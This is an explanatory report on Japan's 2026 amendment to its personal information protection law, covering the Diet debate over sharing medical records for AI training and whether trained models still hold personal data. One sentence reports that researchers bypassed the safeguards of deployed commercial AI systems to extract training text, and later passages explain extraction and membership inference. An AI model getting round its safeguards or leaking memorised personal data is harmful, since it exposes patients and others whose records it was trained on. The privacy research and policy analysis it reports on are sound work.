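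In the January 2026 plan, the commission said businesses were not supervising the contractors that handle their data well enough. Businesses increasingly depend on these contractors, and some contractors had used the data for their own purposes. A small client would also find it hard to inspect a large software company.

Article 30-3 therefore forbids contractors from handling entrusted personal information beyond what the job requires. It makes narrow exceptions for uses based on other laws and for emergency work such as saving lives or disaster relief. The table applies the rule to the insurer's recordings, and its last three answers follow 渡邉's list of uses that fall outside a contractor's job.

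| What the AI service does with the recordings | Within the job? |
|---|---|
| Writes summaries for the insurer | Yes |
| Adapts a model that only the insurer will use | Yes, if the insurer has hired it to do so |
| Trains a general model that it offers to other clients | No |
| Tests a new product of its own | No |
| Mixes them with other clients' data to analyse the whole industry | No |

The service might try to avoid the rule by listing "improving our models" in the contract as part of the job. 渡邉 warns that phrases such as "service improvement" do not justify every use. A contract clause does not make the service's own product development part of the insurer's business.

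A service that will use the recordings for its general model will usually need to receive them as a third party, with the callers' consent or under the statistics exemption. Some insurers will probably refuse to use the exemption, because they would have to announce that they are supplying customers' calls to train another company's AI.

Many cloud contracts rely instead on the commission's published answers, under which a cloud provider is neither a contractor nor a third party if it does not handle the personal data stored on its servers, for example because the contract rules this out and access controls prevent it. The client must still keep the data secure. 渡邉 and 越田 expect this "cloud exception" to survive but consider it risky to rely on if the provider can analyse the data or has a contractual right to reuse it. The exception is hard to apply to an AI service that reads customers'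 documents to answer questions about them.

### Lighter duties for contractors that follow instructions

Under the old law, a contractor that is a business has all the ordinary duties of a business under the APPI, even if it only types paper forms into a database exactly as its client instructed. Article 58-2 of the amendment will exempt such a contractor from most of these duties, but it must still keep the data secure and handle it only as the job requires.

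To qualify, the contractor and client must agree on every aspect of how the contractor will handle the data, and the contractor must keep to the agreement. They must also agree on measures that let the client monitor the work. According to Baker McKenzie, these include a duty to tell the client about data breaches and violations of the contract. Commission rules will add further terms.

An AI service that converts scanned forms into text in a fixed format, returns them and deletes its copies might qualify for the relief. 渡邉 thinks a generative AI service that uses prompts and conversation logs to improve its model or assess its quality probably will not, because the provider is making its own decisions about the data. The relief therefore gives AI companies a modest reason to offer a version of their service that does not learn from clients' data.

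The amendment has no special transitional rule for existing contracts with contractors. Once the new provisions take effect, they will also apply to work under contracts signed years earlier, so 渡邉 advises companies to start with their longest-running cloud and outsourcing agreements.

### Children under 16

Before the revision, the APPI did not set an age at which children could consent for themselves. The commission's guidelines said that a parent or other legal representative generally had to consent for children up to about 12 to 15, which left businesses to choose a cut-off. Article 40-2 sets the age at 16. Below that age, the legal representative gives consent, receives notices and makes requests about the child's data. Baker McKenzie notes an exception for a business that has justifiable grounds for not knowing that a person is under 16.

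The revision will also make it easier to have a child's data deleted or to stop a business from using or sharing it. Suppose a learning app records every mistake a 14-year-old makes in mathematics. Under the old law, the family generally needs one of the specific grounds in Article 35 to make such a demand, but the amended article lets a parent make it without giving a reason.

This right does not apply if the child's legal representative consented when the business collected the data, or if the business plainly needs the data to perform a contract. A parent who clicked "agree" when installing an app may have given up the easier route to deletion. The right will help most where a company collected a child's data without asking a parent.

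The amendment also gives businesses a duty to prioritize the child's best interests. 渡邉 and 越田 think this could guide how the commission views recommendation systems and designs that encourage compulsive use. The duty may matter when a parent's consent is a poor safeguard. The government confirmed in the Diet that an abusive parent can still consent for a child unless a court has removed or suspended their parental authority.

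Online services often don't know how old their users are. They cannot follow the new rules if they ignore age, but asking everyone for identity documents means collecting far more personal information. The government has promised guidelines with examples instead of a single method for all services.

### Facial data

A shop that uses facial recognition converts each face into a numerical code that it can compare with others. The code does not count as sensitive personal information, so under the old law the shop could collect it without consent as long as it stated its purpose. The amendment creates a separate category, mainly for facial data, because a camera can easily capture a face without the person noticing.

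A shop that uses facial recognition still won't need consent to collect facial codes, but Article 21-2 requires it to give a fuller notice. The notice must state the shop's name and address, its representative's name, the fact that it handles this data and for what purpose, the bodily features it uses, and how people can make requests. 渡邉 says a sign reading "facial recognition in use" will not be enough. The shop also may not sell or share the codes under the opt-out procedure.

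People will be able to demand that a business stop using their facial data or delete it, even if the business has done nothing wrong. The government featured this right prominently in its stated reasons for the bill, as quoted by the law firm 大江橋法律事務所 (2026). Tanaka and Wachi call the right unconditional, but Baker McKenzie and 渡邉 report exceptions. The transitional rules suggest that one exception concerns people who have consented to the collection of their data.

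To find a customer's code, the shop might have to scan the customer's face again. The government says the shop may do so temporarily to carry out the deletion but may not use the new scan for anything else.

The definition matters more to AI developers than the notice does. The new category excludes ordinary photographs, as well as video analysed only to count people or measure crowding. A developer that trains an image generator on photographs of faces therefore remains under the ordinary rules, unless it also extracts codes to recognise particular people.

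### Contact details, online identifiers and data lists

A fraud gang can use a list of telephone numbers and notes such as "over 80, lives alone", even if it contains no names. If the list's holder cannot tell who the people are, the list may not count as personal information, in which case the old law does little to control how the holder uses it.

Article 31-2 will forbid businesses to use postal addresses, telephone numbers, email addresses or online identifiers in ways likely to encourage or cause unlawful or unjust acts. It will also forbid them to obtain this information by deception or other improper means. The government has given cookie IDs as an example of an online identifier. The rule will still apply if a company replaces email addresses with codes that it can easily convert back.

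Ordinary marketing remains lawful, and the new rule does not require consent. 渡邉 sees a risk in using generative AI to find and contact people who are psychologically vulnerable or find it hard to say no. Developers and data suppliers could also face questions about how they obtained contact details if they collected them from the web by getting around access controls or registering under false identities.

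The amendment also tightens the opt-out procedure, which brokers can use to sell lists of named people. The old law did not clearly require sellers to find out why a buyer wanted a list. Under the amended law, they must check the buyer's name, address, representative and purpose before handing over personal data, and keep a record.

A fraud gang will lie, and the small fine for lying is unlikely to deter it. The check is more useful against brokers that sell to suspicious buyers, as Business Planning did. A broker that must record each buyer's identity and purpose will find it harder to claim ignorance, and the commission will have those records as a starting point when it investigates.

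### Notices after low-risk leaks

When a data leak is serious enough that a business must report it to the commission, the business must also notify each person affected, unless this is difficult. The amendment lets the business use another measure, such as a public announcement, if people would be adequately protected without individual notices. Commission rules will define these cases.

The commission's secretariat gives the example of a leak containing only internal user IDs, which mean nothing to whoever obtains them, as a case where individual notices would not be needed. 渡邉 and 越田 think the same might apply to an email sent by mistake to a trusted business partner if the partner confirms that it deleted the message unread. Individual notices would still be needed if the leak combined names with contact details, or if people had to change their passwords to protect themselves.

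Fewer notices about trivial leaks could make people more likely to read the important ones. But the business that leaked the data makes the first assessment of the risk, and it has an interest in finding that the risk is low. It must still report the leak to the commission, which can therefore question that assessment. The secretariat also plans to require businesses to report unlawful provision of data to third parties. If it does, a company that wrongly relied on one of the new consent exceptions to share data might have to report itself.

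## May to July 2026, the debate in the Diet

The lower house sent the bill to its special committee on regional revitalisation, children's policy and digital society, and the upper house sent it to its special committee on digital society and artificial intelligence. Both committees concentrated on the statistics exemption, especially for medical records. On 12 May 2026, members of the lower house committee asked whether a business could obtain unpublished medical histories, with names attached, without the patients' consent. The government said it could, as long as it used them only for statistics creation.

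Three days later, *Japanese lawmakers clash over AI-related privacy risks in data-protection bill* (Sakamaki, 2026) reported that opposition lawmakers worried about privacy, while ruling-party lawmakers argued that the changes would speed up data-driven business.

Some critics also thought the bill departed from the law's history. In slides of 13 June on the Constitutional Democratic Party's website, 郡山りょう事務所 (2026), a politician's office, said the law had grown more protective with each revision but now risked letting data circulate without the involvement of the people concerned. However, the 2015 revision, which the slides include, had also loosened the law by letting companies share anonymised information without consent. The 2026 bill went further because it did not require hospitals to anonymise medical records before sharing them.

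### Names on medical records

Members of the Centrist Reform Alliance, an opposition party, repeatedly asked the government to require hospitals to remove names and addresses before sharing medical histories. According to 渡邉's digest of the debate, they feared that "raw data" could reach ministries, local governments, companies and even sole traders. They wanted pseudonymisation to be the normal practice for medical data. *許されぬ本人同意抜きの提供* (2026), an editorial in the Communist Party's newspaper, Shimbun Akahata, condemned supplying such records to companies as a violation of privacy, which it called a fundamental human right.

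The argument for removing names is that a developer needs scans and diagnoses to train a model that recognises tumours, but rarely needs to know whose they are. Removing names also means that anyone who steals the records has to do some work to identify the patients.

Hisashi Matsumoto, the digital minister and a former emergency doctor, accepted much of this. He gave the example of images that track a patient's pancreatic cancer, where a developer doesn't need the patient's name. But he refused to make removing names a general requirement. He said that names are easy to delete from structured data, where they have their own column, but that much medical data is unstructured, and a uniform duty would place a heavy burden on hospitals.

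The government relied instead on a condition already in the bill, that the recipient must need the information for statistics creation. If a hospital carelessly hands over names that are plainly unnecessary and easy to delete, the handover does not meet this condition and is unlawful. The government promised to explain the test in guidelines and said commission rules would require recipients to delete unneeded items as they went along.

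This answers the objection for structured databases but not for doctors' free-text notes, where names can be hard to delete even when the developer has no use for them. The recipient's duty to delete helps only after the names have left the hospital.

Matsumoto had a reasonable point about a strict rule, because nobody can guarantee that every name has been removed from a large body of text. If a hospital's notes mention patients by name 500,000 times and its software removes 99 per cent of the mentions, 5,000 remain, and the hospital would violate an absolute ban despite its careful work. However, the Diet could have required reasonable efforts instead of perfect results. It could also have made an exception for projects that need names, such as matching the same patient's records at two hospitals.

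The government's own remarks about technology weaken its argument about the burden. It told the Diet that Japan is strong in privacy-enhancing technologies, which let people analyse data while exposing less of it. 渡邉 lists several that came up in the debate, and three bear directly on hospital records:

- *Masking software* detects personal details and blocks them, so a hospital could run doctors' notes through it before sharing them.
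- *Secure computation* lets an analyst work on encrypted data and see only the result.
- *Federated learning* trains a model inside each hospital. Only what the model has learned leaves the building, and the records stay where they are.

If these methods work as well as the government suggested, many hospitals could remove most names from their notes at a tolerable cost, or avoid handing over the notes at all. The Centrist Reform Alliance called for their wider use. A member of the ruling Liberal Democratic Party proposed that the government recommend them and write guidelines for medicine and other fields. The government promised only that the commission would study how well the methods work and how to encourage businesses to adopt them.

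A removal rule would have been familiar to medical researchers. According to the International Bar Association's analysis, the health ministry's 2024 guidelines on using medical data to develop AI already cover how to create and manage pseudonymised information. A general duty would have extended this practice to hospitals and developers that do not yet follow it.

渡邉 expects the commission's rules and guidelines to move in this direction anyway, and reads the government's answers as meaning that businesses will in practice have to delete, pseudonymise or technically protect sensitive information before they share it or train on it. That is prudent advice for a company, but the government did not commit to that much. A hospital with badly organised files could still fully comply with the minister's test and send out thousands of names.

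The test also leaves the decision to the hospital and the developer. Patients cannot see what a hospital has sent, so they cannot object that a name was unnecessary. A hospital that wrongly left names in would have shared personal data without the consent it needed, and the commission could discover this by inspecting the data. But an inspection would usually come after the developer already had the names.

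Removing names would not have met every concern, because a rare disease, an age and the name of a small town can be enough to identify a patient. At the hearings in both houses, expert witnesses who wanted more caution also argued that training a large AI model does not anonymise the data used. But the members who asked for removal wanted a modest change that would have reduced the damage from a leak without stopping the projects the government wanted to encourage.

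### The charge that the general law is now looser

Japan already had a special law for the reuse of medical data, the Next-Generation Medical Infrastructure Act. It allows only government-certified businesses to handle the data, which they anonymise or pseudonymise for others to use in research and drug development. Until 2026, this law and the APPI were the main rules on such reuse.

A member of the Centrist Reform Alliance told the lower house committee that the bill reversed this arrangement. A special law on a sensitive subject is normally stricter than the general law, but the bill would let a business with no certification obtain named medical histories and use them to develop AI.

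Suppose a start-up with five employees wants the records of 200,000 patients to train a diagnostic model. It would need certification to handle identifiable records under the special law. Under the exemption, it needs only a hospital willing to supply them, a public notice, a written agreement and compliance with the limits on use, and no official checks its security or competence before it receives the records.

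The government replied that the two laws have different purposes. The APPI is a general law for all fields, and the new exemption waives consent only for creating statistics. The government also argued that a certification requirement would be a barrier to entry and defeat the aim of encouraging data use.

The first part of this reply is somewhat persuasive. A certified business produces records about individual patients and passes them to others. Somebody could later trace these records back to patients even without names, so the state has good reason to choose carefully who produces them. A developer using the exemption, by contrast, may produce only general results and may not pass on the records behind them.

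But the difference in purpose concerns the final output. During the work, the start-up holds the same kind of named records as a certified business, and they would be just as valuable to a thief. Certification guards against careless or dishonest handling at this stage, a risk that depends little on the project's purpose. The government largely left this part of the objection unanswered.

Certification would keep some businesses out, which is partly its purpose. The cost would fall most heavily on small firms and would be hard to justify for three shops pooling sales records. The Diet could have required certification only for large collections of medical histories. It was also already considering the special law, which the same bill amended.

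The government did use certification in the companion bill on digital administration, which the upper house also passed on 10 July. Under that bill, businesses will need certification to request and use data held by the state. Tuoi Tre News gives map information for self-driving cars as an example. A company will not need certification to receive named records from a hospital, though the comparison is not exact, since the hospital is free to refuse.

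The special law will remain useful despite the exemption. Researchers who follow individual patients over many years need records of each patient, which the exemption does not let anyone produce. According to the International Bar Association, the state is also developing its public health databases so that researchers can analyse them together with pseudonymised data produced under the special law. But for a developer that only wants to train a model, the exemption looks like a much easier way to get data. Cabinet Office officials were still discussing further legislation on medical data in May, which may give the Diet another chance to make the two laws consistent.

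### Doctors' duty of confidentiality

A hospital that satisfies the APPI may still break another law, because doctors have a legal duty to keep their patients' secrets. A member of the Centrist Reform Alliance asked how this duty fits with the exemption. A parliamentary vice-minister at the health ministry answered that handing over data under the exemption does not automatically justify a breach of confidentiality. Whether a breach is lawful depends on all the circumstances, including whether the doctor acted appropriately. It counts in the doctor's favour, but is not decisive, if the hospital has followed the bill's conditions on publication, security, written agreement and further use.

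The answer protects patients, but it leaves hospitals with a legal risk. Suppose a hospital gives a developer 30,000 records and meets every condition of the exemption, but leaves some names in the doctors' notes because they were hard to remove. The commission might find nothing wrong. A patient could still complain of a breach of confidence, and a court might ask whether the project was worth it and whether the hospital could have masked the names. The hospital and its doctors would carry most of this risk, even though the developer would get the data.

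The upper house committee heard four expert witnesses on 19 June. According to Shimbun Akahata's *「統計特例」に懸念の声* (2026), Professor Tomohiro Kuroda of Kyoto University Hospital saw no advantage in the exemption and said the hospital would be too afraid to provide patients' data under it. Kuroda warned that the exemption could create distrust among the public, medical institutions and research institutes abroad.

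The newspaper also reports that Kuroda said the exemption came with no duty to protect the data against leaks. This is wrong, since Article 30-2(14) expressly applies the APPI's security duties to data obtained this way. The criticism is partly right, however, because nobody checks a recipient's security in advance, as certification can, and the commission cannot impose a surcharge for a leak.

Kuroda's main point is about trust, which matters because the exemption doesn't require hospitals to share data. Leading hospitals can decline if they fear their patients' reaction or a lawsuit. Developers would then get less data than the government hoped, and might get it mostly from hospitals that had thought less about the risks. Other doctors also had doubts. The Japan Medical Association called the proposal "extremely dangerous", according to *「個情法」改悪* (2026), an article in the business magazine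 FACTA.

The other three witnesses on 19 June disagreed about the bill as a whole:

- Chisako Gono, secretary-general of a national federation of consumer groups, opposed it. She said that it weakened the principle of consent and would do great harm to the protection of individuals' rights. People had complained to consumer groups that shops with self-service tills would not say whether they were collecting facial data.
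- Tatsuhiko Inatani, a professor at Kyoto University, supported it but agreed that data can circulate only if people trust the system.
- Noriya Ishikawa, a lawyer at Nishimura & Asahi, did not think that surcharges would frighten companies away from using data.

*Shimbun Akahata*, which belongs to a party that opposed the bill, gave critics most of the space in its coverage. But its report of Inatani's evidence suggests supporters and opponents agreed that the exemption depends on public trust. They disagreed on whether public notices and penalties could create that trust without consent.

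The duty of confidentiality does not protect all medical information. An employer may know why a worker took six months off, and a health app may hold years of symptoms that its users typed in. If no doctor or other professional with a duty of secrecy is involved, the health ministry's answer adds no protection, and these workers and users depend entirely on the conditions in the APPI.

### How the parties voted

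The lower house committee approved the bill on 21 May and the full house on 26 May. The upper house began its questions on 17 June. Its committee approved the bill on 8 July, and the full house passed it on 10 July. The table shows how the main parties voted, as reported by 渡邉, Jiji Press and *Shimbun Akahata*.

| House | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Lower house | Liberal Democratic Party, Japan Innovation Party, Democratic Party for the People, Team Mirai | Centrist Reform Alliance, Sanseito |
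| Upper house | Liberal Democratic Party, Japan Innovation Party, Democratic Party for the People, Team Mirai | Constitutional Democratic Party, Komeito, Sanseito, Japanese Communist Party, Reiwa Shinsengumi, Okinawa no Kaze, Social Democratic Party |

The Liberal Democratic Party and the Japan Innovation Party governed together. The Democratic Party for the People was in opposition but supported the bill, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Lower House OKs Bill to Revise Personal Info Protection Law*. 渡邉 describes the parties in favour as sympathetic to greater use of data but keen on proper rules, guidelines and enforcement.

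The opponents objected for different reasons. The Centrist Reform Alliance was mainly worried about the sharing of sensitive information, especially medical information, without consent, but it voted for the companion bill. Sanseito opposed both bills over concerns about digital sovereignty and economic security.

The lower house passed the bill on 26 May. The next day, with the upper house yet to vote, Akira Nagatsuma of the Centrist Reform Alliance confronted Matsumoto about it in another committee. The magazine FACTA quotes Nagatsuma accusing the minister of doing whatever businesses told him and questioning whether he was fit to be responsible for the commission. FACTA itself complained that such an important change had gone almost unnoticed by the public.

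In the upper house, the Constitutional Democratic Party, Komeito and Okinawa no Kaze proposed an amendment to remove sensitive information from the exemption entirely. The committee rejected it on 8 July before approving the government's text. 渡邉, whose account of the bill's progress follows the upper house's record, reports that only a minority supported the amendment.

The amendment would have settled the dispute over hospital records by keeping the consent rule for them, but it would also have affected much more than hospitals. Article 30-2(1), the part of the exemption that covers public information, applies only to sensitive information, so the amendment would have left it with no effect. A developer whose web crawler picked up a forum post in which someone described a colleague's depression would have faced the same legal problem as before. A narrower amendment, limited to sensitive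 information that nobody has made public, would have answered the strongest objection without affecting web crawls.

Mikishi Daimon of the Communist Party voted against the bill for a more fundamental reason. Shimbun Akahata reported that he told the committee that people's right to control information about themselves follows from the constitutional right to privacy, and that the administration could not do away with their consent as it pleased. He also objected that the bill did nothing about profiling, which could lead to discrimination, and blamed pressure from big business for the bill's weak remedies.

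Daimon's argument, taken without limits, would also rule out the APPI's older exceptions for public health and saving lives, which few people oppose. A milder version is harder to dismiss, namely that if consent is a right, the state needs a stronger reason to set it aside for psychiatric records than for supermarket receipts. The government gave essentially the same reason for both, that the results would not concern individuals.

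### The supplementary resolutions

When each committee approved the bill, it also adopted a nonbinding supplementary resolution of 14 points on how the government should apply the law. Five parties proposed the lower house resolution, including the Centrist Reform Alliance, which voted against the bill. Seven parliamentary groups proposed the upper house resolution, according to 渡邉's newsletter on the promulgated Act.

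渡邉 reproduces both texts. They follow the same order and often use the same words, but the upper house committee, which voted nearly seven weeks later, added several demands. The table covers the points on AI and sensitive information.

| Subject | Lower house committee, 21 May | Upper house committee, 8 July |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of statistics creation | Avoid a narrow reading that shrinks the exemption in practice | Interpret it properly, so that rights have due protection and AI development does not suffer undue discouragement |
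| Identifying people | Make sure that nobody can identify individuals by matching the data with other information | The same, and take full account of the risk that AI models identify people or infer sensitive information |
| Public notices | The commission should keep track of projects and publish what people need to know | The commission should also demand reports from businesses where appropriate |
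| Sensitive information | Businesses must keep it secure and supervise their contractors | The commission should make its use for statistics a priority for supervision |
| Medical histories | No separate request | Revise the guidelines for medicine and explain how the exemption relates to doctors' confidentiality and research ethics |
| Privacy-enhancing technologies | Consider incentives | Also study the technologies and promote their use |
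| Profiling | Keep studying whether and how to regulate it | The same |

The change in the first row could matter a great deal to AI developers. The lower house committee warned the government against reading "statistics creation" too narrowly. That warning would have helped a company argue that a doubtful project was covered. The upper house committee dropped it and asked for a proper interpretation that also protects people's rights. If the commission has to decide whether training a credit-scoring model counts as statistics creation, each side can cite a committee resolution that supports it.

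The addition on AI models responds to the witnesses who said that training does not anonymise data. Under it, a developer should consider what its finished model might reveal, as well as what it removed from the training data. For example, a model might correctly infer a person's illness from shopping habits even if its training data never included a medical record. 渡邉 advises companies to test their models for such inferences and treat the tests as part of their security measures.

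The two committees asked only for more study of profiling. Members had raised the example of a company that links parents' income with their children's school results and then treats the children differently. The government answered that the existing ban on improper use could cover AI that encourages unlawful discrimination. This gives some protection, but much unwelcome profiling is not unlawful discrimination. For example, a tutoring company that uses a model to identify anxious parents and charges them more may not be breaking any rule.

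Both committees also asked for continued study of collective lawsuits and for more staff and money for the commission. Without the extra staff, the request for priority supervision could have little effect, because inspecting hospital data or testing AI models takes specialists whom companies also want to hire. The Diet could have dealt with this without waiting for the rules, but the resolutions left the government to find the people and the budget.

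渡邉 sees the request on medical histories as a substitute for the failed amendment. The majority kept sensitive information in the exemption and left the missing safeguards to the resolution, the commission's rules and its guidelines. This gave patients weaker protection than the amendment, which would have given them a right to refuse that only the Diet could remove, because the commission can change its guidelines without the Diet's approval.

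Guidelines can still help hospitals, for instance by advising them to mask names in doctors' notes whenever suitable software exists and to have a research ethics board approve the project first. A hospital that followed this advice would have good evidence that it had acted appropriately, but a court could disagree with the commission because the duty of confidentiality comes from other laws.

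## Whether a trained AI model still holds personal data

The statistics exemption is based on the assumption that a trained model, like a table of averages, no longer corresponds to particular people. Expert witnesses in both houses of the Diet challenged this. According to 渡邉's digest of the debate, those who favoured caution said that training a foundation model (a large general-purpose model that developers adapt to many tasks) does not anonymise the data. They argued that a model trained on personal information may still be personal information, and that someone might recover data from it or work out whose records were used to train it.

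The government replied that the exemption requires developers to process the data until the result is no longer information about individuals. It said this goes further than the processing for pseudonymised or anonymised information and makes the risk of re-identification or a leak extremely low. It also promised rules to prevent restoration of the source data. Under existing law, it said, anyone who wrongly reconstructed personal information from statistics would be acquiring it improperly.

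The government was describing the result the law requires, while the witnesses were describing what training does. A model that repeats a patient's notes fails the legal requirement, so the government can truthfully say that every qualifying model carries little risk, but a developer can't learn from this whether its own model qualifies.

The comparison with anonymised information is sound for statistical tables, because a table of averages has no rows for individuals, while an anonymised data set may still have one for each person. But a language model trained on doctors' notes could reveal more than the anonymised data set, because it might reproduce a note with the patient's name in it. The ban on improper acquisition may deter people who set out to reconstruct data, but it doesn't stop a chatbot from disclosing a stranger's diagnosis to a user who asks an innocent question.

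渡邉 and colleagues note that the old law never settled whether a company with a trained model "holds" personal data. They also ask whether licensing a model could count as passing on the data behind it, which the exemption forbids. Developers have money at stake because many of them want to license their models. 渡邉 and colleagues think the answer depends on how much of the data remains in the model and whether anyone could restore it. Article 30-2(11) extends the ban to information outside databases, so a developer could not avoid it just by arguing that a model is not a searchable database. If the commission treated a licence as passing on the data, the licence fees might count as payment for the violation, and the developer could owe them as a surcharge. European regulators have faced the same question about trained models.

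### An average and a rare sentence

Suppose a hospital publishes the average age of 10,000 patients. If ages run from 0 to 100, replacing one patient with another changes the average by at most 0.01 years, or about four days. Nobody can work out a particular patient's age from the average.

Simple statistics can reveal facts about a person when combined. If the hospital reports 212 patients with hepatitis on Monday and 213 on Tuesday, a reader who knows that only one new patient arrived in between learns that patient's diagnosis. The hospital can prevent this by rounding its figures or publishing them less often, and it can see all of them before it publishes.

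A language model's developer adjusts billions of parameters so that the model assigns high probability to the next word, or piece of a word, in the training text. Suppose that text contains a single sentence about a named fisherman in a small port who has a rare blood disease. A model trained without the sentence might complete it with any of 1,000 plausible illnesses. If a model trained with it produces the correct disease in 600 out of 1,000 attempts, that model has almost certainly retained something about the man.

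*Memorisation* is the retention of particular training examples in a model's parameters. *Extraction* means getting a model to output a memorised example, word for word or nearly so. *Membership inference* means working out whether someone's record was in the training data, even if the model never reproduces it. The harm from membership inference depends on the data. Learning that the training data included a page from the public web matters little, but if the data came only from one psychiatric clinic, learning that it included a person's record reveals that they were a patient there.

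A model can output text that matches its training data without having memorised it. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) describes ChatGPT reproducing both a *Star Trek* quotation that was probably in its training data and some original prose that was not. In a test that used only the quotation, ChatGPT's ability to repeat text would have looked like evidence of memorisation. The paper therefore recommends comparing results on training text with results on similar text from outside the training data. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) applies the same principle, pairing tests on Wikipedia entries, public-domain books and emails with tests on text the models should not have seen. It acknowledges that it is often hard to be sure a text was absent from the training data.

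A developer using hospital records could make this comparison more easily than one using web data. It could hold back the notes of 1,000 patients, train on the rest, and test the model on both groups. If the model completed 1 per cent of passages from the training notes and 0.2 per cent from the held-back notes, the 0.8 percentage-point difference would be a reasonable estimate of memorisation.

### What researchers have measured

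Researchers have known for years that language models can reveal training data. According to *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026), early researchers extracted hundreds of exact passages, some rare and sensitive, from models they could only query. Later researchers bypassed the safeguards of deployed commercial systems and obtained training text at scale. Others found that some models with downloadable parameters had memorised certain copyrighted books so thoroughly that the books could be reconstructed almost in full.

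*On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025) credits Carlini and colleagues with identifying three things that increase memorisation: a larger model, more repetition of the text in the training data, and a longer piece of the original text in the prompt. Because of the third, someone who already has part of a medical letter can more easily obtain the rest.

*LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) reports how often three language models, Comma, DFM and OLMo 3, reproduced text from their training data. The researchers gave each model the openings of about 1,000 passages from that data, ten times each, and checked whether it produced the next 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) exactly. They tested DFM on two bodies of text. The table shows the share of outputs that matched, first for all passages and then by how often the passage occurred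 in the training data.

| Model | All passages | Occurs once | Occurs 2–9 times | Occurs 10 or more times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comma | 2.15% | 0.9% | 1.1% | 48.5% |
| DFM, first body of text | 1.93% | 0.8% | 0.6% | 45.0% |
| DFM, second body of text | 1.04% | 0.6% | 4.4% | 100.0% |
| OLMo 3 | 1.28% | 0.2% | 0.9% | 2.8% |

Repetition made a large difference for Comma. Only 26 of its passages occurred ten times or more, but they account for nearly 60 per cent of its matches. DFM's figure of 100 per cent is weak evidence because it rests on two passages. OLMo 3 reproduced its most repeated passages far less often, and its sample was larger, at 211, so repetition does not affect every model equally.

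These results partly support the government. The models failed to reproduce the vast majority of passages, even when given the correct beginning. But a low rate can still affect many people. At Comma's rate of 0.9 per cent for text that occurs once, a model trained on one distinctive passage about each of 200,000 patients would reproduce about 1,800 of those passages. The real number could be lower, because Comma's rate includes some predictable passages, such as standard legal wording. It could also be higher, because doctors often copy earlier notes into new ones, so a long-term patient's history may appear in the records twenty times.

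The same models might behave differently in Japanese. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* cites research which found that, among similar languages, multilingual models memorised more in those with less training text. A developer should therefore test a model in the language of the records.

The evidence on membership inference, which means telling whether an example was in a model's training data, is more reassuring. *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (2025) tested a strong attack on language models with 140 million parameters, trained on 7 million examples. The paper measured success by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that the attack ranks a random training example above a random outside one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The attack never reached 0.7, even when the researchers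 trained 256 additional models for comparison, which few outsiders would have the means to do.

An attack with a low average score can still seriously expose a few people. If an attack identified 1 per cent of training records with certainty and guessed at the rest, its AUC would be only about 0.505, but it would expose 2,000 patients in a data set of 200,000. The models in this experiment were small by current standards, so the result does not establish how exposed records are in the largest models.

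### Medical and statistical models

These percentages come from general language models and do not apply to narrow models, which differ in what they can store and output.

A simple risk calculator might combine 12 measurements, such as age and blood pressure, each with its own weight. The weights take up about 48 bytes, roughly the space of 48 letters of English text. If the developer calculated them from 200,000 patients' records, they cannot contain those patients' histories, so the government's comparison with a table of averages is correct for such a model. The comparison is weaker if the developer used only 30 patients with a rare disease, because each patient then has a large influence on the weights.

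A model that detects lung cancer may have millions of parameters, enough to store some details of individual scans. But in normal use it outputs only a probability of cancer, so it has no direct way to reveal a scan or a patient's name. The more realistic concern is membership inference, which means working out whether a particular scan was in the training data. This may be possible because a model may give more confident answers for scans it was trained on. Developers can reduce the problem by training on many patients and checking performance on new ones. If the developer distributes the model itself, outsiders can also examine its parameters, which may reveal more than the probabilities do.

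Some narrow models hold personal data by design. A nearest-neighbour model classifies a new patient by finding the most similar patients in its training data, so it has to keep their records or something close to them. A developer that licensed such a model would also hand over that data. Since even this old, simple statistical method retains personal data, a model's size alone does not determine whether it is safe.

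The label "medical" is also a poor guide to whether a model holds personal data. A system further trained on doctors' notes to draft discharge letters is still a language model, even if a hospital uses it for only that task. It can write out patients' names and histories, so its developer should test it for memorisation like any other language model.

### Differential privacy

The Diet debate covered several technologies that might reduce these risks. Only differential privacy sets a mathematical limit on what the result of a calculation can reveal about one person. It adds random noise to the calculation, so that the result is nearly as likely whether or not that person's data was included.

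Let M be the calculation, D a data set, and D′ the same data set with one person's data changed. M is differentially private with parameter ε (epsilon) if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results:

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

The parameter ε limits how much one person's data can change the probability of any result. A smaller ε gives more protection. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a patient's record is in the data. The table shows how far the published result could raise that estimate, even if they already knew every other record.

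| ε | Largest change in probability | Highest possible estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 times | 52.5% |
| 1 | 2.7 times | 73.1% |
| 8 | 2,981 times | 99.97% |

The definition of differential privacy allows any value of ε, so a developer that says only that it uses differential privacy has disclosed almost nothing about the strength of the protection. Many practical systems use a looser version that also allows a small probability, called δ (delta), of exceeding the limit set by ε.

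Differential privacy makes statistics less accurate, especially for small groups. With a standard method and ε = 1, the average age of 10,000 patients would typically be off by about 0.01 years, which hardly matters, but the average age of 20 patients would be off by about five years. At ε = 0.1, the typical error for 20 patients would be 50 years, making the figure useless.

Developers can apply the same idea to AI by limiting how much each example can change the model during training and adding noise to the changes. This makes training slower and the model less accurate, especially for rare diseases, where there are few examples. Protection also weakens as developers reuse the data. If a developer trains 12 monthly models on the same patients, each with ε = 1, the overall guarantee may weaken to ε = 12.

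The guarantee also depends on what counts as one person's data. If a developer protects each note separately with ε = 1, a patient with 40 notes may have only the weaker guarantee of ε = 40. The problem is worse on the web, where a person's illness may appear on many pages by different writers, and a developer cannot easily group those pages by person.

Differential privacy does not prevent a model from inferring someone's illness from their shopping habits, because the model can learn the link between the two from other people's data. The upper house committee asked for this risk to be considered, and addressing it requires a separate measure, such as limits on how companies use models.

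### Other safeguards

Removing names and other identifiers before training is the simplest safeguard. If the developer removes every mention of a patient's name, the model cannot learn to connect that name with the patient's illness from those records. It may still repeat the remaining details, which can be enough to identify a patient with a rare disease. The main drawback is that masking software may delete useful words from free text and miss some names. Given Comma's results, it would be sensible to remove duplicate passages too.

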